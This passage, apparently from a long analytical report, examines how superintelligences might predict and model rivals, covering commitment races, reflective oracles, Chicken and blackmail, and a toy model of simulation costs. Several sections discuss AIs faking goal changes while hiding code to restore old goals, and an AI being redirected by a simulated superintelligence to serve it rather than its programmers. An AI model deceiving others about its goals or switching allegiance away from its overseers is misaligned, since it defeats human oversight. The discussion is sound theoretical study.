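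This works even for causal decision theorists, for the same reason as when B simulates A before deciding whether to make paperclips. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to repeating the same game with no fixed end, so it has the same weaknesses. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and some equilibria are very unfair. For example, one agent might insist on defecting against a cooperative partner whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect every time if the partner objects.

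The arrangement also fails if an agent can find out that it is being simulated. A superintelligence might find out by running an experiment the device's builders had not anticipated. Both sides also have to consent to the device and watch its output, so it could help neighbours trust each other but could not help agents that never make contact.

### Two agents that predict each other

When both sides try to predict each other without such a device, they face the same regress as in acausal trade. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) illustrate it with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both are computer programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first program were certain to choose heads, the second would predict this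 and choose tails. The first would predict that and choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was certain to choose heads. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

Two equally powerful agents with limited computing power cannot both run complete copies of each other, because each copy would need all the computing power of the agent running it. At least one of them must use a simplified model of the other.

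Agents that want to cooperate can avoid this problem. They can use the kind of proof described earlier, in which programs establish that they will both cooperate without running each other. Alternatively, each can use a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but has a small probability of cooperating immediately instead. If that probability is 1 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average, and both programs cooperate.

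Enemies have a harder problem. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider matching pennies played once a day for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize, and each sees only the other's moves. Suppose one player, B, has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending with heads.

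1. A predicts tails. A wants to match, so A will definitely play tails.
2. If B is also a good predictor, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong.
3. For both predictions to be right, at least one player must be planning to randomise, and the other must expect it.
4. A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, given its prediction and how much it values the prizes.
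5. The record of past play allows only a finite number of predictions, while the value of a prize can be any number in a range. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero.

So on any day, at least one player is predicting badly. This argument assumes players who think only about the current day, but Foster and Young extend it to patient ones. They consider any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria require both players to randomise over all their options. If there is a little private uncertainty about payoffs, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method it uses.

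The theorem covers perfectly rational players that learn only from each other's actions. It would not apply to an agent that could read its rival's code or reconstruct its goals, which is a reason to study where a rival came from rather than just watch what it does. An outside observer might also find regularities in the players' average behaviour that neither player could exploit.

Even a correct prediction can be useless in this kind of conflict. If the prize is always a dollar, both players' best strategy is to toss a fair coin. A player that knows its opponent is tossing a coin has predicted it as well as anyone can, but wins half the time whatever it chooses. It could have guaranteed the same average by tossing a coin itself, without modelling anyone. Modelling improves on that average only if the opponent makes mistakes, and a superintelligence could expect few from an equal.

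### An ideal predictor

An older result, due to Kalai and Lehrer, is that players will in principle learn to predict each other if each starts out giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. This "grain of truth" is hard to guarantee, because it is hard to find a broad set of strategies that also includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. In the game with prizes of unknown value, a player might believe that its opponent plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Its best response would be to play heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, so an opponent with the same belief about it would be wrong.

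Fallenstein and colleagues laid the groundwork for a solution to this problem, though they did not address it directly, by describing an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number, even if the other program queries the same oracle. If the probability is exactly equal to that number, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If it answers yes half the time and no half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so random answers are allowed. Agents that choose their actions with such an oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, with the oracle supplying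 any randomness they need.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that contains a grain of truth. The set includes every strategy an ordinary computer could follow, along with best responses to reasonable beliefs about the whole set. In a repeated game whose rules they know, agents that use this set come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the rules, they can still do so by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

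No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce better and better approximations, but there is no general way to know how good the current one is. The agents also have to share an oracle. Where a game has several equilibria, different oracles lead to different equilibria, and two superintelligences that developed in separate galaxies have no obvious way to settle on the same one. The result shows that mutual prediction is not contradictory, but is weak evidence that real agents could achieve it.

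*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality for agents with limited computing power. Roughly, a rational agent keeps testing every strategy it can compute efficiently, and follows those that yield the rewards predicted for them. When these agents play against each other, they can settle into many different patterns of behaviour. An agent that knew only that its rival was rational in this sense would still have to find out which pattern to expect.

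### Goals chosen for an audience

A rival that expects others to model it might change what it wants as well as what it does. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI may have instrumental reasons to alter its final goal. This is an exception to Bostrom's expectation that agents will protect their final goals from change. They give three conditions that would usually have to hold:

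- The AI expects to do better, judged by its old goal, if it changes to the new one.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser needs help from a neighbour and promises a reward. Once it has the help, handing over the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips. The neighbour expects this and refuses. If the maximiser visibly changed its goal so that it hated breaking promises, the neighbour would help, and there might be more paperclips in the end. The same method can make threats believable, or make an agent a poor target for blackmail. An agent that would hate to get less than 80 per cent of a disputed sum can expect others to offer it 80 per cent. But two such agents would get nothing from each other, so each has a reason to commit itself first.

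Complete honesty is not always the best goal to display. Suppose an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The attacker learns nothing from an AI that everyone knows can lie, so it always raids the fields. If a raid causes a loss of 10 and destruction a loss of 100, the AI that can lie loses 10 every time, while the one that can't loses 50 on average.

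Miller and colleagues think that goals would be hard to hide, because others could infer what an agent values from its choices unless it made choices that served its goals less well. An agent spread over light years would find this even harder, since it would have to store its code in many places and coordinate the deception among them. But it would gain most by persuading others that it had changed its goal without really doing so. For instance, it could adopt the new goal and hide a program that would later restore the old one. Others would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

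If this is right, studying a rival's makers reveals less about its goals than Miller and Turchin hope. A survey of civilisations might show which goals superintelligences start with, but not which ones they adopt after meeting other powerful agents. The agent would also have to predict whom its rivals had met and what those agents had wanted from them. Detecting disguised goals could become a contest in which each side keeps improving its methods. Such a contest is a better reason to keep investing heavily than a survey that soon becomes accurate enough.

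In the most competitive environments, though, an agent may learn less from modelling its rivals. Miller and colleagues argue that if agents can survive only by being nearly as good as their peers at winning allies and deterring enemies, the survivors will end up with almost the same goal, whatever they wanted at first. An agent could then use the environment alone to predict much of what a rival wants. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it, by contrast, doesn't need to please anyone and will probably keep its original goal.

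The argument is weaker for agents that can make themselves trustworthy in other ways. An agent that followed an updateless decision theory might keep its promises without caring about promises for their own sake, and could show others how it makes decisions instead of changing its goal. Others would still need some way to inspect it.

### Language models as opponents

Today's language models offer a small test of how hard it is to infer another player's beliefs from its behaviour. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had several models play hide-and-seek against simple computer opponents. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. Each test had 20 matches of 50 rounds. Some opponents repeated simple patterns, while others modelled how the player was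 learning. Because the researchers had the opponents' code, they knew exactly what each one believed and how likely it was to make each move.

In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 records of past rounds and asked it to predict the opponent and choose a move. Over 54 decisions, it picked the best move 66.7 per cent of the time when it had to estimate the opponent's beliefs itself, and 96.3 per cent of the time when the researchers told it the true beliefs. In a separate test with 216 decisions, its estimates of those beliefs had about twice the squared error of answering "50 per cent" every time.

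Success in the game was a poor guide to whether a model understood its opponent. Against an opponent that modelled its learning, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 points more per match as hider when asked to write down the opponent's likely strategy and next move before choosing its own. It showed no clear improvement as seeker. Larger models were not consistently better. Against the same opponent, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored worse in both roles than the 3-billion-parameter version. By contrast, *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026) found that larger models were better at tracking opponents' future moves in a game where players try to name the number closest to a set fraction of the group's average.

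Memory also seems to matter. In *Readable Minds* (2026), an experiment with poker-playing language models, the players based their deceptions on a model of their opponent only when they could remember earlier play.

GPT-5.4's difficulty is weak evidence about superintelligence. More capable models have already replaced it, and a superintelligence might easily infer from 50 rounds what GPT-5.4 could not. The opponents were also short programs with fixed rules. The game had only two options, so Xie and colleagues could not always tell a player that tracks beliefs from one that follows a simple rule of thumb. None of the models had to decide how much effort to put into studying its opponent.

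## Reasons to avoid modelling rivals

A superintelligence that could model its rivals accurately might still do better not to model some of them. Free information never lowers an agent's expected utility under Good's theorem, which assumes that nobody responds to what the agent knows. But a rival that can tell what the agent has learned may exploit that knowledge. A detailed model of a hostile mind may also be dangerous to run.

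### When it hurts to see

In the game of Chicken, each driver can yield or hold firm. Each cell of this table lists the agent's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival yields | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Agent holds firm | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If both choose at the same time, the agent should hold firm only if it thinks the rival is less than 10 per cent likely to hold firm. In one equilibrium, each holds firm 10 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1.

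Now suppose the rival can lock its steering wheel, and knows that the agent will see whether it has. If the wheel is locked, the agent gets −1 by yielding and −10 by holding firm, so it yields. The rival foresees this, locks the wheel and gets +1. Being able to see the lock has lowered the agent's result from −0.1 to −1.

If the agent can't see the rival lock its wheel, the lock doesn't affect what the agent does. A rival that knows this has no reason to lock its wheel, so the two are back in the original game. The agent can even gain the advantage itself by locking its own wheel where the rival can see it.

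Seeing still helps against a rival that locked its wheel long ago for reasons unrelated to the agent. A blind agent that holds firm 10 per cent of the time has an expected payoff of −1.9 against such a rival, while an agent that sees the lock yields and gets −1, which is 0.9 better. But if the rival commits only because the agent can see, seeing leaves the agent 0.9 worse off in this example. Good's theorem covers only the first case, where the rival would have committed anyway.

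Ignorance protects an agent only if its rival believes the agent is ignorant. The agent would lose nothing by modelling the rival in secret, as long as the rival still thought it was ignorant. The rival might suspect this, so the agent would have to prove that it had not modelled the rival. A driver in a game of chicken can prove that he can't see the other car by wearing a blindfold, but a superintelligence would find it much harder to prove that none of its computers had ever predicted what the rival would do.

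### Racing to commit

When agents can model each other, working out a rival's policy can reveal that it is committed, just as a driver in a game of chicken can see that the other has thrown away the steering wheel. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this gives each agent a reason to commit before it learns about the others. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

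"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn things. A rival could fix its policy a billion years after the agent comes into existence and still win the race, if the agent predicts that policy before choosing its own.

Suppose each driver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already committed to holding firm. If the other has not, each driver expects the other to yield on seeing its commitment. A driver that waits expects the other to commit, which would force it to yield. Committing therefore has an expected payoff of −0.1 and waiting has one of −1, so both drivers commit and get −10. Committing has the higher expected payoff whenever a driver puts the chance that the other has already committed below 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent.

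Agents can also end up in conflict while trying to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs, A and B, each commit to punishing bullies but use different formulas to decide which demands are fair. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives about 67 units and B about 33. If A has committed to fighting for 67 and B to fighting for 50, they go to war, and each regards the other as the bully.

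Kokotajlo argues that an AI could bind itself to a threat far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. This is his answer to the objection that people seldom make such threats or fight over them. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately could not commit herself to doing it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. A threat can extract no more than the target would lose if the threatener carried it out, so an agent much stronger than its rivals has little to fear from their threats.

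### Ways out and what they assume

Some proposals for avoiding these races require no knowledge of the particular rival. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one of them considers $5 each fair. If its rival demands $8, it could accept 62 per cent of the time and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. The rival then expects $4.96, slightly less than from a fair split, so the demand doesn't pay. This assumes that rivals foresee the refusals and respond to them, and that they have similar ideas of fairness. A rival that has irrevocably committed to $8 will not back down, and the deal will fail 38 per cent of the time.

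*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposes that an agent should think for as long as it likes, commit, and only then simulate the other side. On this view the agent is under little time pressure, because it mainly needs to commit before it reads the other side's commitment.

In the post's example, two agents each decide how much of a pie to demand before seeing the other's demand. If both ask for 49 per cent, both can have it. If both ask for 51 per cent, each cuts the other down to 49 per cent, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. The punishment has to depend on the shortfall, or a greedy agent could ask for 70 per cent at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30. But the waste grows quickly as demands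 rise, and two agents that each asked for 60 per cent would end up with 20 per cent each. The proposal therefore relies on superintelligences guessing each other's demands closely without modelling each other in detail.

The post's author later found what may be a fatal flaw in this argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any stubborn rival that committed before the rival could have known about the exception. Such a rival cannot have been trying to exploit the exception, so adding it avoids a fight without encouraging anyone to be stubborn. But if agents generally do this, those that blindly commit to being stubborn win after all.

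In a game of chicken, an updateless agent, which acts as it would have committed to act beforehand, may refuse to swerve even after seeing that its rival has locked the steering wheel. A rival that predicts this has no reason to lock the wheel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, argued in the discussion of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that such an agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything, unless a rival would punish it for knowing something and end up worse off for doing so.

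Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn freely, but it must still decide in advance which of its choices will depend on what it learns. Letting a choice depend on the rival's behaviour allows the agent to avoid a crash, but also allows the rival to manipulate it. Soto sees no general rule for making this trade-off, because the best policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and agents with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash. He also doesn't think greater intelligence is sure to help, since a more intelligent agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

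One commenter preferred a compromise, in which the agent is updateless about its observations but takes full account of its own calculations. Modelling a distant rival is a calculation, so this agent would never have a reason to avoid it. The commenter accepted that the agent would sometimes lose out.

A policy fixed early may also overlook something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider Chicken against a rival that predicts the agent perfectly. With the payoffs in the table, the agent does best by always holding firm, because the predictor then yields. But some rivals may be "crazy", meaning that they hold firm whatever the agent's policy is. If more than 2 in 11 rivals are like this, the agent does better to yield to any rival that holds firm. (Macé and colleagues give prevailing a payoff of 0 instead of +1, which puts the threshold at 1 in 10.)

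Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent that chose its policy before thinking of crazy rivals should, once it thinks of them, switch to the policy it ought to have chosen if it had been aware of them from the start. To do this, the agent needs some way to decide what probability it should have given to a possibility that had never occurred to it. Ordinary predictors can also exploit this approach by holding firm so that the agent starts to wonder about crazy rivals and then yields. Macé and colleagues still prefer it to an approach that can't be exploited but sometimes keeps the agent on a policy it now considers mistaken.

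In some games, agents need to know more about each other to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that commits unconditionally to cooperating gives the other a reason to defect. It can instead commit to cooperating only if the other makes the same conditional commitment, which makes mutual cooperation stable. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), this requires the agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. An agent that refused to examine its rival could not use this method.

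Agents that can't prevent clashes might make them less destructive. Two drivers could arrange to lose 3 each in a crash instead of 10, while still choosing as though they would lose 10. They would crash no more often, and each crash would do less harm. This is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change that leaves every agent at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. The drivers don't need to agree on what is fair, but each needs some assurance that the milder crash won't make the other bolder.

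### Four dangers of modelling a distant mind

A commitment race can hurt an agent even if it completely controls its model of the rival. Yudkowsky's Arbital article on distant superintelligences lists four further dangers, some of which come from the model itself.

One reason is that a detailed enough model of a hostile superintelligence would be a hostile superintelligence, running inside the agent. It might find a weakness in the agent and take control. Yudkowsky thinks people should be as unwilling to have a simulated one near them as a physical one. The agent would have some advantages, such as being able to pause the model or give it less computing power, but a weaker model would also be a less reliable guide to the original.

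The agent might also reach damaging conclusions about what causes its experience. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how this could happen to an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers want:

1. The AI identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives.
2. It works out that a distant superintelligence may be running, say, a million simulations of AIs like it, none of which can tell that they are simulated.
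3. It concludes that its own keystrokes almost certainly come from the simulator.
4. It starts to serve the simulator instead of the people at the keyboard.

A distant superintelligence could mislead an AI without any contact, solely through the AI's own model of what the superintelligence would do. By running simulations that take little computing, the superintelligence could gain control of everything the AI's civilisation would later own. It would gain even more if the AI believed in simulations that the superintelligence had never run.

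One commenter on the article thought that ordinary learning would limit the damage. An AI that was 99.999 per cent sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of errors, but it should learn to stop making such predictions after a hundred had failed. The reply was that the belief might be true. If the AI can predict the superintelligence well enough to see through a bluff, the superintelligence has a reason to run the simulations for real, and methods that remove only false beliefs would then offer no protection.

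This attack works only on an agent whose goal refers to the causes of its experience. A paperclip maximiser has no programmers to obey, so a simulator could not take their place, though it could still offer rewards or make threats.

The third danger is blackmail. An AI might model a paperclip maximiser and conclude that the maximiser will do something terrible unless the AI secretly adopts paperclips as its own goal. In the forum post on commitment races, an AI aligned with human values simulates other ways history could have gone. In one of them it finds a paperclip maximiser that knows some civilisations will simulate it. The maximiser announces that it will later simulate those civilisations and torture anyone who failed to make paperclips. Switching off the simulation doesn't help, because similar maximisers may really exist elsewhere. The threat could not have influenced the aligned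 AI if it had never run the simulation.

The usual defence against blackmail is to commit to ignoring threats before simulating any rival that might make them. A blackmailer that predicts each target accurately will not waste resources threatening one that won't give in. A cruder blackmailer might threaten everybody. If it gains 1,000 units from each target that gives in and uses 1 unit to punish each one that refuses, it comes out ahead as long as about one target in a thousand gives in. An agent that always refuses might therefore still be punished, even though the blackmailer gains nothing from it.

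The fourth danger is harm to simulated minds, which Yudkowsky calls "mindcrime". A detailed model of an alien civilisation could contain beings who suffer, and the agent might create and delete billions of them during its research. This risk would deter only an agent that cared about such beings.

### An AI that does not think about aliens

Yudkowsky proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He makes an exception for a Sovereign, his term for an AI that people trust to act on a large scale without their supervision. He grants that the restriction would have to overcome an instrumental pressure to think about aliens. His safety advice therefore supports the view that such an AI would think about distant superintelligences by default.

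A commenter on the article found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence unconvincing for three reasons. First, the worry would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens was the most effective way to make it powerful. Second, an AI with enough computing power to simulate a hostile superintelligence would also be thinking about how to think, so the real question would be whether it could judge its own robustness accurately, a problem designers have to solve anyway. Third, researchers who raise fears that sound crazy need especially strong arguments, or people will dismiss their other concerns too.

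Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a powerful AI designed to use only a fraction of its abilities. If it thought deeply about hostile superintelligences, it could end up containing a mind that was smaller than itself but had no such limits. He agreed that explaining this to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously would not be a high priority for him.

His reply is reasonable for an AI that people deliberately restrict. It applies much less to a superintelligence that uses all its resources to pursue its own goal, because it would be no more restrained than the mind it was modelling and would usually have far more computing power.

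The discussion of the simulation attack contains a more practical objection. One participant thought it "pretty futile" to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Arbital credits with noticing the attack, asked that it not be named after him. He supported thinking about strange failures, but believed researchers should concentrate on more ordinary ones for now.

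### What the agent could still study

An agent that wants to avoid manipulation can often learn about rivals in general without examining any individual rival. Suppose there is an equal chance that 5 per cent or 30 per cent of rivals are crazy in Macé and colleagues' sense, and that the rest predict the agent's policy. Without further information, the agent does best to hold firm against everyone, with an expected payoff of −0.925. If it could learn the true share first, it would hold firm if the share were 5 per cent and yield if it were 30 per cent, for an average payoff of −0.275. Learning the share is therefore worth 0.65 to the agent, more than half of what it loses by yielding once.

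Miller and Turchin's sampling of civilisations is safer than close study of a particular neighbour. A single rival that commits to holding firm hardly changes the result, so sampling gives it little reason to commit. This protection is weaker if many distant rivals reason alike, because their choices could then together change the share of rivals that hold firm.

Their scheme also uses a shallower kind of model, in which the agent simulates only the makers of a superintelligence. This reduces the two risks that Miller and Turchin mention in *Our Reality*: that a simulated superintelligence harms the real world, and that other superintelligences treat the simulation as a hostile act. They would have some grounds for this, since an accurate copy of them could reveal their bluffs and passwords.

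Simulated makers are not completely safe either. A commenter on the post pointed out that people who believed they were in a simulation might have more to gain by breaking out than by preventing disaster in the unsimulated world. They also suggested that some simulations may exist to test whether the minds inside can work out where they are and escape. An agent that planned to run millions of simulations might well start with such tests. The tests would add to its research, but it might run fewer simulations if they kept revealing new ways out.

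Committing before modelling rivals can reduce the amount of modelling an agent needs to do. Once it has bound itself to hold firm against everyone, learning which rivals will yield won't affect that decision, though it may still want to know how strong they are, where they are and what they would trade. But an agent that commits to a flexible policy, such as yielding only to rivals that would have committed anyway, has to find out which rivals those are. This could require more modelling than if it had made no commitment.

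A new AI has the strongest reasons to avoid modelling rivals altogether if it can't yet protect itself from what it might simulate, or if its designers gave it a goal that a simulator could redirect. Such an AI could put off detailed modelling until it was more secure. A mature superintelligence would face less danger from its models, but would still have to consider what its rivals could infer from its having run them.

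## How much of its resources the agent would spend

People who expect superintelligences to study their rivals have said little about the resources this would take. In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin expect a great many simulations, but they don't estimate how many or how much computing they would need. Bostrom gives numbers for a similar project, simulating humanity's past. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, he estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. A civilisation with many such computers could run a huge number of these simulations with a tiny fraction of its resources.

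Bostrom's estimate shows what an agent could afford. What it would choose to spend depends on how much each further simulation improves its decisions.

### A toy model of a survey

A simple model can illustrate this choice but not predict it, because nobody knows how much a superintelligence would lose by misjudging its rivals.

Suppose an agent can perform R computing operations over its lifetime. It simulates n civilisations, using c operations for each, to estimate what share produce hostile superintelligences, and then builds defences based on that estimate. Chance will make the estimate slightly wrong. If a single result has variance σ², which measures how much civilisations differ, the average of n independent results has variance σ²/n.

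Suppose also that the agent's loss grows with the square of its error, so a small error in its defences does very little harm and a large one does a lot. It then expects to lose kσ²R/n by misjudging its rivals, where k converts squared errors into a fraction of its resources. Adding the computing for the simulations gives its total loss:

L(n) = kσ²R/n + cn

One more simulation reduces the first term by about kσ²R/n² and increases the second by c. The agent should keep adding simulations until these two amounts are equal, which happens at:

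n* = σ√(kR/c)

The simulations take cn* operations in total, so their share of the agent's resources is:

cn*/R = σ√(kc/R)

Suppose R = 10⁸⁵ operations, c = 10³⁶ and kσ² = 0.01, so that an agent relying on a single simulation would expect to lose 1 per cent of its resources through bad judgement. The best number of simulations is then about 3 × 10²³. Running them would take one of Bostrom's planet-sized computers ten billion years, but would use only about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ of the agent's resources.

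The square root in the formula keeps the share small. An agent with four times the resources should run only twice as many simulations, so the share halves. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in clinical trials. A larger trial makes doctors more likely to choose the better treatment for everyone else, but leaves fewer people to benefit from the choice. In one example, the existing treatment works half the time, and the new one's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. According to the formula, doctors should test the new treatment on 10 people if 100 have the disease, and on 1,000, or only a tenth of 1 per cent, if a million have it.

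### Changing the numbers

The values of R and c come from Bostrom. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives 10⁸⁵ operations as a rough minimum for what humanity's descendants could perform with the matter and energy they could reach. Bostrom's calculation assumes about 10⁴⁷ operations a second for each star and 10¹⁸ seconds of starlight. Pablo (2022), an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. The upper figure gives 10⁸⁵ operations and the lower gives 10⁸³.

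Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates that simulating human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. These factors come to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, so the printed range is about ten times too low, though Bostrom says that even larger errors would not matter much to his argument. A simulator interested in AI could skip most of history. Simulating eight billion people for 30 years, at 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain, takes about 10³⁶ operations.

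Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* counts more stars, about 4 × 10²⁰, but assumes only 10⁴² operations a second for each. Over the same 10¹⁸ seconds, that gives 4 × 10⁸⁰ operations. One commenter on Miller and Turchin's post suggested a much lower figure for each brain, perhaps 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. At the top of that range, simulating only 1,000 key decision-makers for 30 years would take about 10²⁶ operations.

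| Assumptions | R | c | Best number of simulations | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10⁸⁵ | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Bostrom's lowest printed figure for human history | 10⁸⁵ | 10³³ | 10²⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| The highest figure his factors give | 10⁸⁵ | 10³⁷ | 10²³ | 10⁻²⁵ |
| Only 1,000 key people, for 30 years | 10⁸⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Arbital's figures for stars and computing | 4 × 10⁸⁰ | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
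| One planet-sized computer for one year | 3 × 10⁴⁹ | 10³⁶ | 550,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The share is tiny in every row, although the assumptions differ by many orders of magnitude. With kσ² at 0.01, the share reaches 1 per cent only if a single simulation takes 1 per cent of the agent's resources, and then the agent should run just one. A new AI confined to a data centre and running at 10²¹ operations a second would need about 30 million years for one simulation of 10³⁶ operations, so it would have to use methods that need less computation.

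The agent would also spend less if it were less likely to meet a rival, because a mistake about rivals does no harm if there are none. If it thinks the chance of meeting one is one in a million, k is a million times smaller, and both the number of simulations and the share of its resources spent on them fall by a factor of a thousand.

The agent might want to answer many questions instead of one. Suppose it has m questions, each needing its own simulations and carrying an equal part of the total stakes. The total share of its resources that it spends is then √m times larger. With a million questions, the share rises from 3 × 10⁻²⁶ to 3 × 10⁻²³, and it reaches 1 per cent only with 10⁴⁷ questions.

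Errors shared by all the simulations are a more serious problem for the model. Suppose half of all rivals are hostile, so σ² is 0.25 and k is 0.04, and a false assumption about biology makes every simulation overstate that share by one percentage point. Running more simulations wouldn't correct the error, which loses the agent about four millionths of its resources. That is more than 10²⁰ times what it spends on the simulations. By Arbital's count of stars, the agent should be willing to give up the output of more than a thousand trillion stars to correct the mistake. Finding out how life and minds work could therefore take far more resources than running the survey, though much of that knowledge would also be useful for other purposes.

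The model also assumes that the agent always has an equally good use for its spare resources. This is true of a paperclip maximiser, but an agent that cares only about its home planet may have little else to do with distant galaxies. Bostrom thinks such an agent might keep improving its safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply diminishing returns, because new resources would keep getting easier to acquire. It could devote a large share of its resources to studying rivals just because it has few other uses for them.

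### When modelling decides who wins

A rival that is trying to outguess the agent gets harder to predict as the agent studies it more, unlike the civilisations in the survey. Economists describe such struggles as contests, in which each side spends resources it can't get back and its chance of winning depends on how much the other side spends. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's review of the field, includes lawsuits, lobbying and wars among its examples.

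The standard version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose two superintelligences want the same prize, worth V, and the one that models the other better tends to get it. If the agent spends x on modelling and its rival spends y, the agent wins with probability x/(x + y). Its expected gain is:

V · x/(x + y) − x

Spending one more unit raises the expected prize by Vy/(x + y)², so the agent should stop when this equals 1. If the two sides are evenly matched, x equals y, so the gain is V/(4x) and each side spends V/4. Two superintelligences contesting 1,000 galaxies would each spend 250 galaxies' worth of resources modelling the other. Their chances would still be even, just as if each had spent only a token amount.

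In the survey, a larger prize reduces this share, but in two other contest models it doesn't. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the classic Tullock contest, the contestants use up the same fraction of the prize whatever it is worth. It also examines a contest in which the cost of effort grows with the square of the effort, where a larger prize leads the contestants to use up a larger fraction of it.

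How much each side spends depends heavily on how much modelling improves its odds of winning. Tullock's general formula raises each side's spending to a power, ε, before comparing the amounts. With two contestants and ε no greater than 2, each spends ε/4 of the prize. If ε is 0.1, so that even doubling the effort hardly improves the odds, each spends 2.5 per cent. If ε is 2 or more, the contestants together spend the value of the whole prize on average, according to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021).

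Both weapons and models are likely to matter. Suppose each of two sides has strength equal to its spending on weapons to the power 0.9, multiplied by its spending on modelling to the power 0.1. Each then spends 22.5 per cent of the prize on weapons and 2.5 per cent on modelling. With more than two sides, each spends less but the total is larger. Ten evenly matched contestants each spend 9 per cent of the prize, or 90 per cent in total, by Corchón's formula with ε at 1.

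These fractions are of the prize, not of everything the agent owns. If only 1 per cent of its territory is in dispute, a quarter of the prize is 0.25 per cent of its resources. An agent facing a much weaker rival would also spend less. If the rival can spend only a ten-thousandth of the prize, the agent does best to spend about 1 per cent of the prize, and wins 99 per cent of the time.

Two equal rivals could save a lot of resources by agreeing to limit their modelling, but the agreement would be hard to enforce. If they agreed to spend 2.5 per cent of the prize each, one that secretly spent 13 per cent would win about 84 per cent of the time. Cheating would be harder to detect than under a treaty limiting warships, because inspectors might never find a computer that was predicting the other side's decisions.

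### Which model fits which rival

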